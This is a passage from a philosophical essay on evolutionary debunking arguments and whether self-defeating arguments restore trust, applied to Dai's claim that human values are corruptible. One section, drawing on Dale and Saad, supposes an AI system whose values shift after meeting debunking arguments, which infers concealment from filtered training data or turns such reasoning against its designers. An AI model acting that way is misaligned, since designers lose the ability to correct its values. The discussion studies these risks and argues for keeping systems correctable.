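To support the claim that human values fail nearly everywhere outside familiar situations, a defender of the corruptibility argument has to infer how far we should trust the mind from the nature of the mind. Philosophers have argued over this kind of inference for about two decades in the debate about evolutionary debunking, which is also the source of the numbered version of the self-defeat reply. Both sides of that debate have developed their arguments in far more detail than anyone did in the discussion of Dai's argument.

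### The evolutionary argument in premises

Richard Joyce and Sharon Street published influential versions of the argument in 2006. Joyce illustrated his with a belief pill. In Dale and Saad's retelling, you believe that baobabs are native to Australia, and then you discover that somebody slipped you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery is an undercutting defeater, because the pill would have given you that belief wherever baobabs grew. Joyce thinks that our moral convictions come from an innate capacity that evolved to foster cooperation, and that we can explain them without supposing that there are any moral truths. Street argues that we have no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so natural selection is extremely unlikely to have led us to them.

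The target is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's mind or language. Koon's version of the argument has four premises:

- *Empirical premise.* We have good reason to think that natural selection favoured our moral instincts mainly for functions other than producing true moral beliefs.
- *Etiological principle.* (An etiology is a causal history.) If realism and the empirical premise are true, the balance of independent evidence suggests that our moral beliefs are unreliable, unless we can confirm them with some other faculty whose history raises no similar doubts.
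- *Autonomy clause.* We have no such faculty.
- *Epistemic principle.* If the balance of independent evidence suggests that our moral beliefs are unreliable, they lose their justification.

It follows that if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified. Many debunkers take this as a reason to give up realism and keep the moral beliefs.

"Independent" evidence is what remains once we apply the independence requirement. A realist therefore cannot answer the debunker by relying on moral beliefs, since those are what the debunker has called into question. For example, she cannot argue that well-being is good, that natural selection led us to seek it, and that selection therefore led us to a good part of the moral truth, because her first premise is a moral belief. The autonomy clause matters because, although someone who distrusts her eyes can touch the wall, nobody has a second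 sense for wrongness.

In the corruptibility argument, the mind's reliability is also inferred from what the mind is like, and step (d), an unstated principle about trust, serves as the epistemic principle. The argument has no equivalent of the autonomy clause, since Dai accepts that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other to some extent.

The main difference is that the debunker objects to where a moral belief came from, while Dai objects to what some inputs do to a mind. If the debunker's objection is good, a woman has as much reason to doubt that cruelty is wrong on a quiet Sunday as she has during a sales pitch. Dai can suspect her judgment during the pitch and trust it on Sunday, though he partly shares the debunker's concern, because he thinks our intuitions formed in a narrow range of circumstances. We can also compare a mind before and after corruption, but there was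 never a human moral sense untouched by evolution with which we could compare our own. And the worry about corruption does not depend on moral realism. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, it is no mystery that our attitudes match it, but a fraudster can still deceive a donor about whether her money helps anyone.

### The charge that debunking debunks itself

Vavova, Berker, and Levy and Levy raise an objection to debunkers that depends on moral and epistemic beliefs being on a par. The debunker's epistemic principle is a norm about belief, like the rule that we should expect the future to resemble the past, or that we may believe what others tell us unless we have reason to doubt it. The critics argue that if our evolved instincts about fairness could match mind-independent facts only by a remarkable coincidence, the same is true of the evolved instincts about evidence behind these norms.

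In 2011, De Cruz and colleagues raised a wider worry, which Kyriacou's *Are Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Self-Debunking?* describes as a concern about the reliability of our cognitive processes. Plantinga had the same concern when he argued that belief in unguided evolution undermines trust in one's own mind. The debunker relies on evolved reason throughout, as in Machuca's example of epistemic self-refutation.

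Kyriacou thinks debunking arguments have a deeper problem than reliability. Debunkers typically conclude that there are no normative facts of the sort realists believe in, but whether a belief is justified is itself a normative question. If there are no facts about justification, nobody is justified in believing anything, including evolutionary theory. He applies this objection to the philosopher Guy Kahane's short version of the argument, which relies on the premise that evolution does not track evaluative truth. Kyriacou says this premise is evaluative and so undermines itself. That seems mistaken, because the premise is a descriptive claim about a process, like the claim that a bathroom scale does not track the temperature. The evaluative part is the step from "does not track the truth" to "not justified", and his objection does have force against that step.

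Griffiths and Wilkins tried to formulate a principle that would justify scientific beliefs but undermine moral ones. They would trust a kind of evolved belief if its truth helps explain why it was useful to our ancestors. Ancestors who could tell where a cliff ended were more likely to survive, so common sense passes, and science passes by extension. Moral and religious beliefs fail because they could have been useful whether or not they were true. Kyriacou replies that our Pleistocene ancestors gained nothing by believing this principle, so it fails its own test. But they gained nothing by believing Newton's law of gravitation either, and we trust that law because the abilities that produced it are reliable. Kyriacou considers this answer and says it does not help so long as there are no facts about justification. He has a point, because successful predictions can confirm a physical law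 but not a claim about what anyone ought to believe.

He also limits his charge by assuming that facts about justification, if there are any, cannot be reduced to natural facts. Some philosophers think they can be, and that calling a belief reasonable only means that it is likely to be true given the evidence. On that account, the debunker can keep her epistemic principle as a claim about probabilities.

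The same move can be made for step (d) with very little theory. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of ten verdicts on strange cases. She then expects about nine of them to be right. If she also accepts that most of her verdicts on such cases are wrong, her opinions are inconsistent, and she can see this by arithmetic without relying on her instincts about evidence. So parity with moral beliefs is a weaker objection to Dai than to the debunker, because Dai needs only a modest rule about confidence, while a debunker of realism needs a rule that removes the justification for a whole class of beliefs.

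### How debunkers have tried to escape

Koon's first answer to the parity charge is that researchers broadly agree that moral instincts evolved chiefly to promote cooperation, but little or no research exists on how instincts about evidence evolved. So nobody can yet debunk our instincts about evidence, and the parity fails. Koon advises debunkers not to rely on this for long, because natural selection may have favoured trusting testimony and expecting regularities for something other than insight into mind-independent facts about justification. These habits may have helped our ancestors form true beliefs about their surroundings, or helped members of a tribe believe the same things, whether or not the things were true. Koon does describe one history that would exempt epistemic beliefs, in which people have no special instincts about evidence and instead use a general ability whose function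 is to reach the truth on any subject.

The concession may go too far. If our rules of evidence evolved because they led to true beliefs about the world, then they do what most people want from such rules, even if no further facts make them correct, so only the tribal history should alarm someone who cares about the truth.

Street's response is more radical. She is a constructivist about epistemic norms, meaning she thinks they depend on our own attitudes. Koon thinks this protects her from a charge of inconsistency, because evolution makes our access to epistemic facts puzzling only if those facts lie outside us. If they lie in our minds and institutions, we can learn them by introspection and by observing how people think.

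Chappell, in *Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015), objects on behalf of realism. He takes Street to rely on the principle that someone should give up a belief if she learns that causes insensitive to the truth produced and sustain it, and she has no independent grounds for expecting it to be accurate. He then applies the principle to itself. People can coherently reject it. It is an abstract philosophical claim, so its truth has no effect on what anyone believes. And there seem to be no independent grounds for expecting our opinions about it to be accurate. So, by the principle's own standard, anyone who accepts it should give it up.

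According to Chappell, Street replies that she is a constructivist "all the way down", so the principle is true for a person if every coherent development of her present beliefs commits her to it. Chappell answers that a realist can coherently reject the principle, for instance by holding that humans' evolved starting points happen, by luck, to lie near the moral truth. That position might be implausible, but as long as it is coherent, the principle isn't true for the realist, whom Street wanted to persuade.

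Chappell seems to show that Street cannot force a consistent realist to agree with her. But rejecting the principle raises a problem. One of his commenters had met a man who announced that the world was about to end because he had seen it in a vision. If the causes of a belief don't matter, the commenter said, the man could dismiss the drugs he had taken as irrelevant. Chappell admitted that this sounded awkward, but replied that such a vision is poor evidence that the world will end in any case, and that the drugs were "neither here nor there". His reply is harder to accept in cases of corruption. A man who learns that a chatbot chose its argument by testing thousands of them for their effect on people like him has learned something important, even if he cannot find a flaw in the argument.

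Constructivism may also be vulnerable to debunking. Dale and Saad point out that the claim "moral facts depend on our attitudes" does not seem to depend on our attitudes, so evolution might have misled us about that too. Berker has made a similar argument. Koon answers that nobody knows which psychological faculties lead people to constructivism, let alone what those faculties evolved to do. But Koon advised debunkers not to rely on this same appeal to ignorance.

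Replying to De Cruz, Sterpetti concedes that neither scientific reasoning nor debunking arguments track the truth, so the debunker does not exempt her own reasoning. Kyriacou objects that this gives up scientific knowledge, and then asks whether Sterpetti knows that scientific reasoning fails to track the truth. If he does, at least some of his reasoning about science tracks it. If he does not, he has given nobody a reason to agree with him. The same question arises if he claims only a justified belief instead of knowledge. Kyriacou seems right. Sterpetti's debunker is consistent, but she can no longer claim that other people should believe her conclusion.

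Other debunkers might hope to avoid self-defeat by rejecting the view that a person should move toward the opinions of equally competent people who disagree with her. That view seems to undermine itself, since competent philosophers reject it. But the philosopher Wittwer has argued in a book chapter that rejecting it does not let debunkers escape self-defeat. This is not surprising, since a debunker still needs some principle on which evidence of unreliability takes away justification. Any such principle is a claim about what people ought to believe, and a critic can ask how she came to find it plausible.

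### Debunking one class of moral beliefs

A debunker who targets only some moral beliefs has less to defend. Peter Singer suggests that we recoil from pushing a man to his death because for most of our history people could kill only at close quarters. He sees no such evolutionary explanation for the belief that five deaths are a greater tragedy than one. Kahane, Vavova and the philosopher Folke Tersman answer that arguments like this one also undermine the beliefs they are meant to spare. If our concern for relatives is suspect because it evolved, so is the impartial concern that people reach by reasoning outward from it. The belief that pain is bad surely had survival value too, and Singer's utilitarianism would make little sense without it.

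Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, grants for the sake of argument that these particular arguments overreach, but denies that all such arguments must. The defence depends on what undermines a belief. Cosker-Rowland requires good reason to think both that some particular cause produced the belief and that this cause would have produced it even if it were false. It is not enough that we would have held the belief even if it were false. A jury with fingerprints, DNA and eyewitnesses would still convict if a vast conspiracy had framed the defendant, but that possibility does not make its verdict unjustified, because the jurors have no good reason to believe in the conspiracy.

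Cosker-Rowland supports the principle with a story about Blake, who volunteers for an experiment in which she watches a video, reads some data on virtual reality therapy for anxiety, and finds the data compelling. Later the experimenters tell her that half the participants watched a video with subliminal cues priming them to read the data as favourable, and that everyone in that group did so. They will not say which video she watched. This casts doubt on her belief in the therapy, although she may have reasoned perfectly well. If the chance of priming had been one in a thousand, the news would hardly weaken her belief.

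How much Blake should worry depends on how often people come to believe in the therapy without being primed. Suppose that there were 100 participants, that all 50 who were primed believed in it, and that 25 of the others did too. Then 50 of the 75 believers were primed, so Blake, who is a believer, has a two-thirds chance of having been primed. If all 50 of the others had believed in it, her chance would be one half.

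The critic suspects that the corruptibility argument is one of the persuasive but wrong arguments Dai warns about. To apply Cosker-Rowland's principle, she needs some idea of what share of the arguments that convince careful readers are wrong. If the share is high, those who accept Dai's argument are in Blake's position. If it is very low, the bare possibility that the argument is wrong should trouble them no more than the possibility of a conspiracy troubles the jury. Dai expects such arguments to exist, but that does not establish whether the share is high or low.

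Cosker-Rowland adds that we should sort beliefs by the process behind them rather than by their content. Alice, who has never heard of the experiment, reads all the research on the therapy and concludes that it works. The problem with Blake's belief doesn't apply to hers, though they believe the same thing. So the critic has to find something wrong with how people came to accept Dai's conclusion, not just observe that it is abstract and concerns values.

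Regina Rini argues that even limited debunking leads to an infinite regress. She thinks a debunker who claims that a process is insensitive to moral truth must show that a reliable process led her to that claim, then that a reliable process led her to this further claim, and so on. Cosker-Rowland answers that the debunker only has to lack good reason to think her judgment unreliable. This stops the regress, but it is a rather lenient general test, because someone who never examines the sources of her opinions will have little reason to suspect any of them. A defender of the corruptibility argument should at least have examined the sources of her own opinions.

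### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, raises a further objection, which does not depend on the parity of moral and epistemic beliefs. The fact that evolution selects for fitness rather than truth is not by itself a reason to distrust our moral beliefs. Evolution shaped our beliefs about cliffs and tigers in the same way, and those are mostly accurate because true beliefs about such things help people survive. To justify distrust, the debunker also needs a premise Vavova calls *Gap*, that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones. Almost everybody accepts it, since hardly anyone thinks we are morally required to have as many babies as possible. But a person who accepts it must already have some idea of what morality requires.

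The dilemma concerns what we may assume when we assess the debunker's argument. If we may rely on some moral beliefs, we can assume that pain is bad and survival good, notice that evolution inclined us to believe both, and use these beliefs to correct the others. If we may rely on none, then for all we know morality is about whatever is adaptive, so we have no grounds for accepting *Gap* and no evidence that evolution misled us. Vavova compares this second case to being asked whether two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing by someone who refuses to tell you anything about the contents. She claims only that the debunker has given us no good reason to think our moral beliefs hopelessly wrong, not that she has shown them to be true.

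She argues that if we give up all our moral beliefs, we also give up what we would need to recognize a mistake in them. This objection differs from the self-defeat reply, which is that the debunker is reasoning with a discredited faculty.

Koon thinks the argument rests on a false general rule, that people can't establish their own unreliability on a subject without knowing or assuming something about it. In one of his counterexamples, a child named Madeleine hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on television and asks her father whether she is a good judge of where such fields are present. He says no. She now has good reason to distrust any judgment she might make about them, though she has no idea what they are. In another, Marcus has many beliefs about these fields and learns that neuroscientists gave him those beliefs through a chip in his brain to swindle him out of his inheritance.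 He should drop the beliefs and regard himself as a poor judge of the subject, and he can see this without knowing anything about the fields.

Koon's most interesting case is a belief chosen by roulette. Each pocket on the wheel stands for a different set of beliefs about some subject, and the sets largely contradict one another, so most of them must contain many false beliefs, whatever the truth is. In the simplest version, a fair wheel has 37 pockets, each with a different answer to the same question, and at most one answer can be right. The ball has at most a one in 37 chance of landing on the true answer, and we can work this out without knowing the question.

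Vavova anticipated something similar with the example of a person who knows nothing about American politics and draws a name from a hat to find out who the 19th president was. He has about a 2% chance of being right. She agrees that he should expect to be wrong, but only because he already believes that nothing connects the draw with the presidency, such as a magnet pulling his hand toward the right name. She thinks we cannot say that evolution and morality are similarly unconnected unless we know something about morality.

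Koon's wheel seems to avoid this objection, because the calculation requires only that the wheel is fair and that the truth does not depend on where the ball lands. The second condition does assume something about the subject, and Koon allows an exception when a belief is true because the ball landed on it. But the assumption is thin and formal, and Vavova permits formal assumptions of this kind, including that moral truths do not depend on our attitudes. She thought they would not be enough to support *Gap*, and she may be right, but the wheel provides evidence of error without *Gap*.

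It is much less clear whether evolution resembles a fair wheel. Koon argues that small differences in our ancestors' circumstances could have given us very different moral instincts. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, yet chimpanzees are brutally violent and bonobos far more peaceful. The primatologist Richard Wrangham attributes the difference to chimpanzees having to compete with gorillas for food, while bonobos, on the other side of the Congo River, did not. Koon accepts that a few instincts, such as avoiding pain and caring for one's children, would have evolved under almost any conditions. For these the wheel is loaded, but it may be loaded towards truth or falsehood, so the calculation gives no result. These instincts also supply the beliefs that Vavova would use to correct the rest.

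### What the dilemma implies for corrupted values

Evidence of corruption fits Koon's examples better than evidence from evolution does. He notes that contradictions among a person's judgments can show that those judgments are unreliable, even to someone who knows nothing about the subject. The order effects in the trolley experiments are nearly this kind of evidence. A persuader that selects arguments only for their power to convince resembles the chip in Marcus's brain, because in both cases whoever shaped the belief did not care whether it was true.

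Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues that discovering an outside influence on a belief undermines it in some cases and not in others. She discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation trained at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. He had chosen Oxford, and it disturbed him that he might accept the distinction for that reason. Learning that someone hypnotized you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine should shake the belief. But every belief reflects some influence that has no bearing on its truth, and if all such influences were disqualifying, nobody would be justified in believing anything. For the corruptibility argument, this means that a change in someone's values after a conversation, a book or a move to another country isn't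 by itself evidence of corruption. We also need reason to think that the influence would have had the same effect whether or not it was leading the person toward something better.

If we may rely on some of our moral beliefs, Vavova's dilemma is at first encouraging about corruption. A man whose new friends have taught him to despise foreigners may still believe that one should not punish people for things they did not do, and he can use that belief to criticize what he has learned. The region claim allows for this because it leaves some moral beliefs uncorrupted. But he has to know which ones. If his friends have also persuaded him that foreigners share a collective guilt, he will consult his beliefs about punishment and find that they support his contempt. Other people who have not had the same experience can tell him that he has changed, which is a check that a species misled by evolution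 would lack. An AI system that gave the same persuasive arguments to a whole population might remove that check.

Vavova concludes that nobody can get evidence of error about all of her beliefs at once. Koon's counterexamples do not show otherwise, because each involves learning of a fault in one area by relying on judgment in another. Madeleine trusts her father, Marcus trusts whatever told him about the chip, and anyone who reasons about the wheel relies on arithmetic. Someone who claims that all our judgment is faulty has no other area of judgment to rely on.

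### Debunking arguments as inputs to AI systems

A debunking argument can itself change someone's values. Dale and Saad consider this possibility for AI. They argue that evolutionary debunking bears on the alignment problem in three ways, and that writers on alignment had overlooked it.

Evolutionary debunking arguments may affect whether the alignment problem can be solved. Alignment presupposes that there are values AI systems should be aligned with and that we can find out what they are. If evolution has left our values deeply and irremediably mistaken, we cannot even make a reasonable guess. Dale and Saad do not endorse so sweeping an argument, and they suggest that it may be more sensible to reject an argument that implies much of what we believe is mistaken than to rebuild our beliefs around it. But they point out that even a bad argument can cause difficulty, because an engineer whose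 evidence misleadingly supports the sweeping argument should not simply build her values into a machine.

Debunking arguments may also limit which values are suitable for aligning AI systems. Many proposals would align these systems with human preferences, perhaps combined by some fair procedure. If people disregard the interests of digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation available to their ancestors, that would be a reason not to let the procedure exclude those interests. An argument that lowers our confidence in our own moral views could also make us take seriously views we had dismissed.

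A capable AI system will probably come across debunking arguments whether or not its designers want it to. If it first meets them after training, its values may shift when nobody is prepared. If its designers try to remove every trace of the arguments from its training data, it may notice the omission and infer that they had something to hide. If they train it to accept every debunking argument, they would quickly lose control of its values, because such arguments are easy to invent. It could also apply the same reasoning to its designers, since its values came from people who often influence others by means that have little to do with truth.

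Dale and Saad recommend building systems that err toward changing their values too little, while leaving humans able to correct them, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, whereas responding well would not make a dangerous system safe. They suggest, among other things, a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks that could act only when a large majority agreed, reasoning that a single argument is unlikely to mislead them all in the same direction. They admit that this suits only situations where it is safe to do nothing for a while, which excludes driving on a motorway, for example.

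This advice does not depend on whether debunking arguments are sound or defeat themselves. Dale and Saad treat them as a kind of argument Dai would recognize, an abstract argument about values that might be right or wrong and could do great harm if a powerful agent accepted it too readily. An agent that cannot tell whether such an argument is right may reasonably become less sure of its values without rushing to replace them.

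## Whether a self-defeating argument restores the trust it removed

If the critic is right about the scope premise, anyone who distrusts human judgment must also distrust the judgment behind the corruptibility argument, so nobody should accept that argument. But the critic also wants to show that people may go on trusting their judgment as before. For that she needs the restoration premise, that no reason for distrust remains once the argument has failed. This can sound like common sense, since a man has nothing to answer if the only accusation against him collapses. Koon uses a story about a drug to test the corresponding premise in the dispute about evolution.

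### Eric and the drug

Eric has just formed opinions on several difficult moral questions he had never thought much about. He then learns that he has taken Stopsucarin, an imaginary drug that distorts people's reasoning about everything normative, meaning everything to do with what they ought to do or believe. It impairs his judgment of what his evidence supports as much as his judgment of right and wrong, and he cannot feel it working. He has no opinion from before he took the drug about how to respond to news like this, so he can't rely on one now. After careful thought, he decides that he isn't justified in keeping his new moral opinions and suspends judgment on those questions.

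Most of us would say that Eric has done well, especially for someone on Stopsucarin. Koon then applies the self-defeat reply to him:

1. Suppose that the news about the drug removes Eric's justification for his new moral opinions.
2. If it does, it also removes his justification for his new opinions about evidence, because the drug distorts those too.
3. If he has no justification for those, he should not accept the principle about evidence that led him to drop his moral opinions.
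4. If he should not accept that principle, the news does not remove his justification for his moral opinions.
5. So the news does not remove his justification for his moral opinions, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

By this reasoning, Eric should ignore the evidence that he has taken the drug and keep every moral opinion he formed under its influence. Koon points out that if the original reply is sound, this one should be too. Its second step is more secure than the original's, because it follows from what the drug does, while the critic of evolutionary debunking has to guess how our instincts about evidence evolved. Anyone with evidence that all her normative reasoning is impaired could dismiss that evidence in the same way. She could not do so if a milder drug had distorted only her moral reasoning, so she would have to drop her moral opinions after taking the milder drug but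 could keep them after taking the stronger one.

Koon thinks the mistake is in step 4, which corresponds to the restoration premise. Eric has good reason to doubt his principle about evidence, but this doesn't make his moral opinions any more trustworthy, because they came from the same impaired reasoning. So he should, on Koon's view, suspend judgment about everything normative, not just about evidence. Koon imagines Eric concluding, with growing dismay, that he can't trust his moral opinions, the principle that made him doubt them, or even his judgment that the drug casts doubt on the principle.

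Eric's story works partly because he can read the label on the bottle. Koon stipulates that the drug does not interfere with learning or remembering facts about the drug. He concedes that one can still ask whether Eric knows he is interpreting the label correctly, but says that Eric needs only good reason to think his reasoning is impaired, not certainty. Some of the evidence for human corruption resembles the label, such as the ratings of the boxcar cases that shifted with the order of the questions. The analogy between human minds and image classifiers is unlike the label because it relies on the kind of abstract judgment Dai distrusts. And if all human judgment is unreliable, so is the judgment we use to read labels, and Eric's story is not much of a guide.

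Eric can also simply wait for the drug to wear off and think again. Our species can't escape its own nature by waiting, so we would give up far more by suspending judgment. That might be a reason to act on our opinions anyway, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

### Evidence that works without the argument

If nobody should accept an argument's premises, it is puzzling how the argument could remove anyone's justification for anything. Koon offers two explanations. One is that an attitude weaker than acceptance may be enough when all of someone's normative judgment is in doubt. It seems to Eric that a true principle about evidence counts against his opinions, and it seems so because there is such a principle. The other is that the evidence removes the justification, and the argument only makes clear what the evidence means. In that case the critic may be right that the argument undermines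 itself, but the beliefs it targets still lose their justification. Andrew Moon, a philosopher Machuca cites, similarly thinks that arguments against the reliability of all our faculties defeat themselves but can still defeat the beliefs they target.

The second explanation is more natural. A drunk driver may be too drunk to work out what a breathalyser reading implies about his driving, and his passenger may explain it badly, but the reading is still a reason for him to stop. Similarly, the experiments on question order would be relevant to how much we should trust people's moral verdicts even if Dai had never written anything.

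The breathalyser is useful because people have thoroughly tested the link between its readings and bad driving. No one has tested the analogy between image classifiers and human values in this way, so a defender of the region claim has to argue for it rather than cite test results. The critic can then again question her reasoning.

Koon also admits in a footnote that although Eric ought to suspend judgment, he cannot rationally be confident that he ought to, because that is a normative judgment too. Nor can he trust any reason he thinks of for suspending it. Philosophers may accept that people can have duties they cannot recognize, but Dai was giving advice. If we are all in Eric's position, Dai cannot rationally be confident that AI designers should stop assuming that humans are safe.

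The critic's objection is fair, but it also applies to her own conclusion. "People may go on trusting their judgment" is a normative claim, and nobody in Eric's position could be confident of it either. Lacking confidence is also different from believing that one ought to lack it. Eric can stop being sure of his moral opinions without settling what he ought to think. Similarly, an engineer who no longer knows what to make of human approval, and isn't certain that her doubts are reasonable, still lacks the confidence she would need to treat approval as the final test of a system.

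### Plantinga's loop

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has studied what happens when someone tries to get her trust back by doubting her doubts. His target is naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he says it is self-defeating to combine naturalism with the idea that human beings evolved from simian ancestors, though he isn't attacking that idea on its own.

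The argument concerns the probability that our cognitive faculties are reliable if naturalism and evolutionary theory are both true:

P(R | N & E & C)

Here R is the claim that our faculties are reliable, N is naturalism, E is the claim that the faculties evolved by natural selection, and C describes what faculties we have and what sorts of beliefs they produce. According to Plantinga, the ultimate function of evolved faculties is survival, not true belief, so we should be agnostic about the probability of R given N, E and C. Merricks (2002), in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*, outlines a version in which this probability is either low or "inscrutable", meaning that we can't tell what it is, so someone who believes N and E has an undercutting defeater for R. Since all her beliefs depend on those faculties, she also has a defeater for each of them, including N and E. Plantinga adds that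 nothing can defeat this defeater, and concludes that it is irrational to accept both N and E, even if they are true.

One reply is that our ancestors needed fairly accurate beliefs about cliffs and predators. Plantinga answers that this might justify trust in perception and memory, but not in the faculties that produce our beliefs about logic, mathematics and science, including evolutionary theory. Dai's critic argues very similarly that people may judge familiar things well, but that the region claim isn't about anything familiar.

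The weakest part of the argument may be the word "inscrutable". Not knowing how reliable something is differs from having evidence that it is unreliable. If a passenger has no idea how often her pilot makes mistakes, her ignorance is not evidence that he makes many. Whether she needs a positive reason to trust him is a separate question.

Plantinga also considers a naturalist who tries to escape by using the restoration premise. She grants that she should doubt her faculties. But her reason for doubting them came from those same faculties, so she should doubt that too. Then she no longer has a reason to doubt anything, and she goes back to believing in naturalism, evolution and the reliability of her own mind. Plantinga replies that those are the beliefs she started with, and they gave her the reason for doubt in the first place. So she has to doubt her faculties again, then doubt her doubt,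 and so on. He calls this a "paralyzing dialectic" and says that after a few rounds one could be excused for joining Hume in a game of backgammon. (David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, reported that dinner, backgammon and the company of friends cured the gloom his skeptical reasoning had brought on.)

The corruptibility argument can produce the same loop. A reader finds Dai's premises convincing and concludes that her judgment is suspect. Then she notices that she used that judgment to assess the premises, and she stops doubting it. But if her judgment is sound, it was sound when she found the premises convincing, so she has reason to doubt it again. To keep trusting her judgment, she has to find a flaw in a premise or in the reasoning. That would be an ordinary objection, and she wouldn't need the self-defeat reply.

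The loop doesn't show that anyone's faculties are unreliable or that naturalism is false, and it gives no more reason to stop at doubt than at trust. The naturalist goes round it only because she thinks that doubting her reason for doubt restores her trust. If Koon is right, it doesn't, and she stays in doubt, as Eric does. If the restoration premise is true, her trust returns, but so does the argument that removed it. The critic doesn't get lasting trust in either case.

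Plantinga does not doubt his own faculties. He thinks the naturalist should escape the loop by giving up naturalism, since he sees no similar problem in believing in both evolution and God. A critic of Dai could likewise give up the idea that human minds resemble machine-learning systems, but she would need a better reason than its unsettling consequence.

Machuca compares the loop with a problem for the view that people should move toward the opinions of equally competent opponents. When someone who holds this view meets an equally competent philosopher who rejects it, she should become much less confident of it. But once she has, she no longer has much reason to defer to him, and her original reasons for the view start to seem good again, so she has to defer to him again. Other rules for lowering one's confidence can create the same loop when they apply to themselves. The loop may be easier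 to escape for someone whose confidence can settle between full trust and none.

### The purgative and the ladder

Machuca points out that a skeptic can use a self-defeating argument without believing it, contrary to what we have assumed so far. The skeptic can take what his opponents already accept, such as evolutionary theory and the ordinary rules of inference, and show them what follows from it. Similarly, an auditor doesn't have to believe a company's figures to use them to show that its accounts do not add up. Machuca quotes the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who thought that a skeptic could legitimately assume science in order to refute it, since this would be a reductio ad absurdum.

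This way of arguing is ancient. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and philosopher, is the main surviving source for Pyrrhonism, a skeptical tradition whose followers tried to suspend judgment instead of asserting that nothing can be known. He argued at length that proof does not exist, and then considered the objection that if his argument is a proof, proof exists, and if it is not, nobody has to accept it. Sextus gave several answers. In two of them, he compared his argument to a purgative drug, which leaves the body along with the fluids it drives out, and to a ladder that a man can kick away after climbing it.

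Both comparisons imply that the restoration premise is false. The fluids don't come back when the purgative leaves the body, and the man doesn't fall when the ladder does. But a purgative, unlike an argument, works whatever the patient believes. Someone persuaded by an argument usually has only its reasons to support her new belief, so if she discards them, the belief has no support. The comparisons suit Sextus, who wanted to end up with no belief on the matter, better than Dai, who ends up with a definite opinion about when human judgment fails.

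In *The Self-Effacement Gambit*, Woods calls an argument self-effacing if people who changed their beliefs as it recommends would lose their support for its premises. He finds it hard to see how kicking away the ladder in this way could be rational, whatever its other virtues. One of his examples concerns logicians who have proposed systems without the rule that if A proves B, and B proves C, then A proves C. To make a good case for such a system, they have to show that it can still produce ordinary mathematics, and Woods says that the available demonstration uses the rule. Anyone who gave up the rule because of that demonstration would no longer be entitled to rely on it.

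Woods thinks it is irrational to change your beliefs for reasons you would no longer accept afterwards, because you would have to cite those reasons if someone asked why you had changed your mind. If he is right, people can resist many challenges to their current beliefs by showing that the challenges are self-effacing.

This is a serious argument for the critic, but it seems to go wrong in Eric's case. Once Eric has suspended judgment about everything normative, he can't justify having done so. Woods's test would therefore count against suspending judgment and leave Eric with the opinions he formed while on the drug. He couldn't justify keeping those either, but the test applies only to changes of belief. That restriction is reasonable when the existing beliefs are sound, but much less so when their soundness is in question.

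Woods doesn't think that blocking an argument in this way settles the matter. If our view of a subject gives us good arguments against it, that flaw is itself a reason to revise the view, and we can cite it without relying on the original argument. The strength of this reason depends on what we would lose by revising. Woods argues that we should set aside such challenges to basic logic and mathematics, because we couldn't compare theories without logic and mathematics. Moral beliefs get only limited protection, since we could still compare theories after drastically revising our moral beliefs. This suggests that the self-defeat objection defends our ability to count and infer better than it defends our values, which are what Dai mostly worries about.

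Some philosophers would welcome an argument that undermined itself. Koon discusses the universal error theorist, who thinks that all claims about what people ought to do or believe are false. She can't assert a principle about evidence, but she can show that the principles people accept conflict with one another. If those principles also undermine themselves, she has found another conflict, which she would expect if natural selection had shaped our norms without selecting for consistency.

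Machuca suggests that when a skeptical argument defeats itself, the fault may lie in reason rather than in the skeptic. We use our best methods carefully and conclude that we aren't justified in relying on them. He compares this with logical paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. In such cases, the norm of avoiding incoherent beliefs may conflict with the norm of respecting the evidence. Machuca thinks we can't dismiss out of hand the possibility that reason undermines itself, but he doesn't assert that it does. He also thinks that arguments in favour of our faculties are circular, so he suspends judgment about whether we are justified in trusting those faculties. He describes this as simply how he reacts, perhaps because of his philosophical training, and says he cannot tell whether it is objectively correct.

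The comparison with paradoxes is not enough to justify general doubt about reason. Logicians disagree about "This sentence is false", but they have not stopped trusting arithmetic because of it. People seem able to tolerate a contradiction on one subject and reason normally about others. Machuca's position is consistent, but he gives up the claim that other people ought to share his reaction, so his position is less useful for defending the corruptibility argument. A defender can still tell alignment researchers who trust careful reasoning that, by their own standards, they should worry about corruption. The researchers can respond by giving up one of those standards, and the argument gives them no basis for choosing which one.

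### Claims that would be unsupported if they were true

The critic has a better argument that doesn't depend on the restoration premise. It comes from a dispute about the philosopher Bart Streumer's error theory, according to which there are no normative properties, so nothing is ever a reason to believe or do anything. A natural response starts from the premise that if the theory is true, there is no reason to believe it, and concludes that there is in fact no reason to believe it. Streumer objects that this doesn't follow, because the premise only describes what would be the case if the theory were true. Only someone who already believed the theory could draw the conclusion. He does agree that we have no reason to believe it, but only because he thinks nobody is psychologically able to, and he still recommends coming close to believing it.

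Chevarie-Cossette (2019), in *Self-Defeating Beliefs and Misleading Reasons*, agrees that the quick argument is invalid but thinks it can be repaired. The missing premise can't be that there is never a reason to believe something false, since scholars before Galileo had good reasons to believe Aristotle's physics. What matters is that we *know* that the error theory would leave us without reasons if it were true. Chevarie-Cossette relies on this principle:

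If we know that a claim is false if there are any reasons to believe it, then we have no reason to believe it.

His defence of the principle uses the idea of a misleading reason, a reason to believe something false. If there are reasons to believe the error theory, the theory is false, so those reasons are misleading. Someone who knows this is like a spy who learns that her informant either works for the enemy or has no information. She doesn't need to find out which before she stops relying on him.

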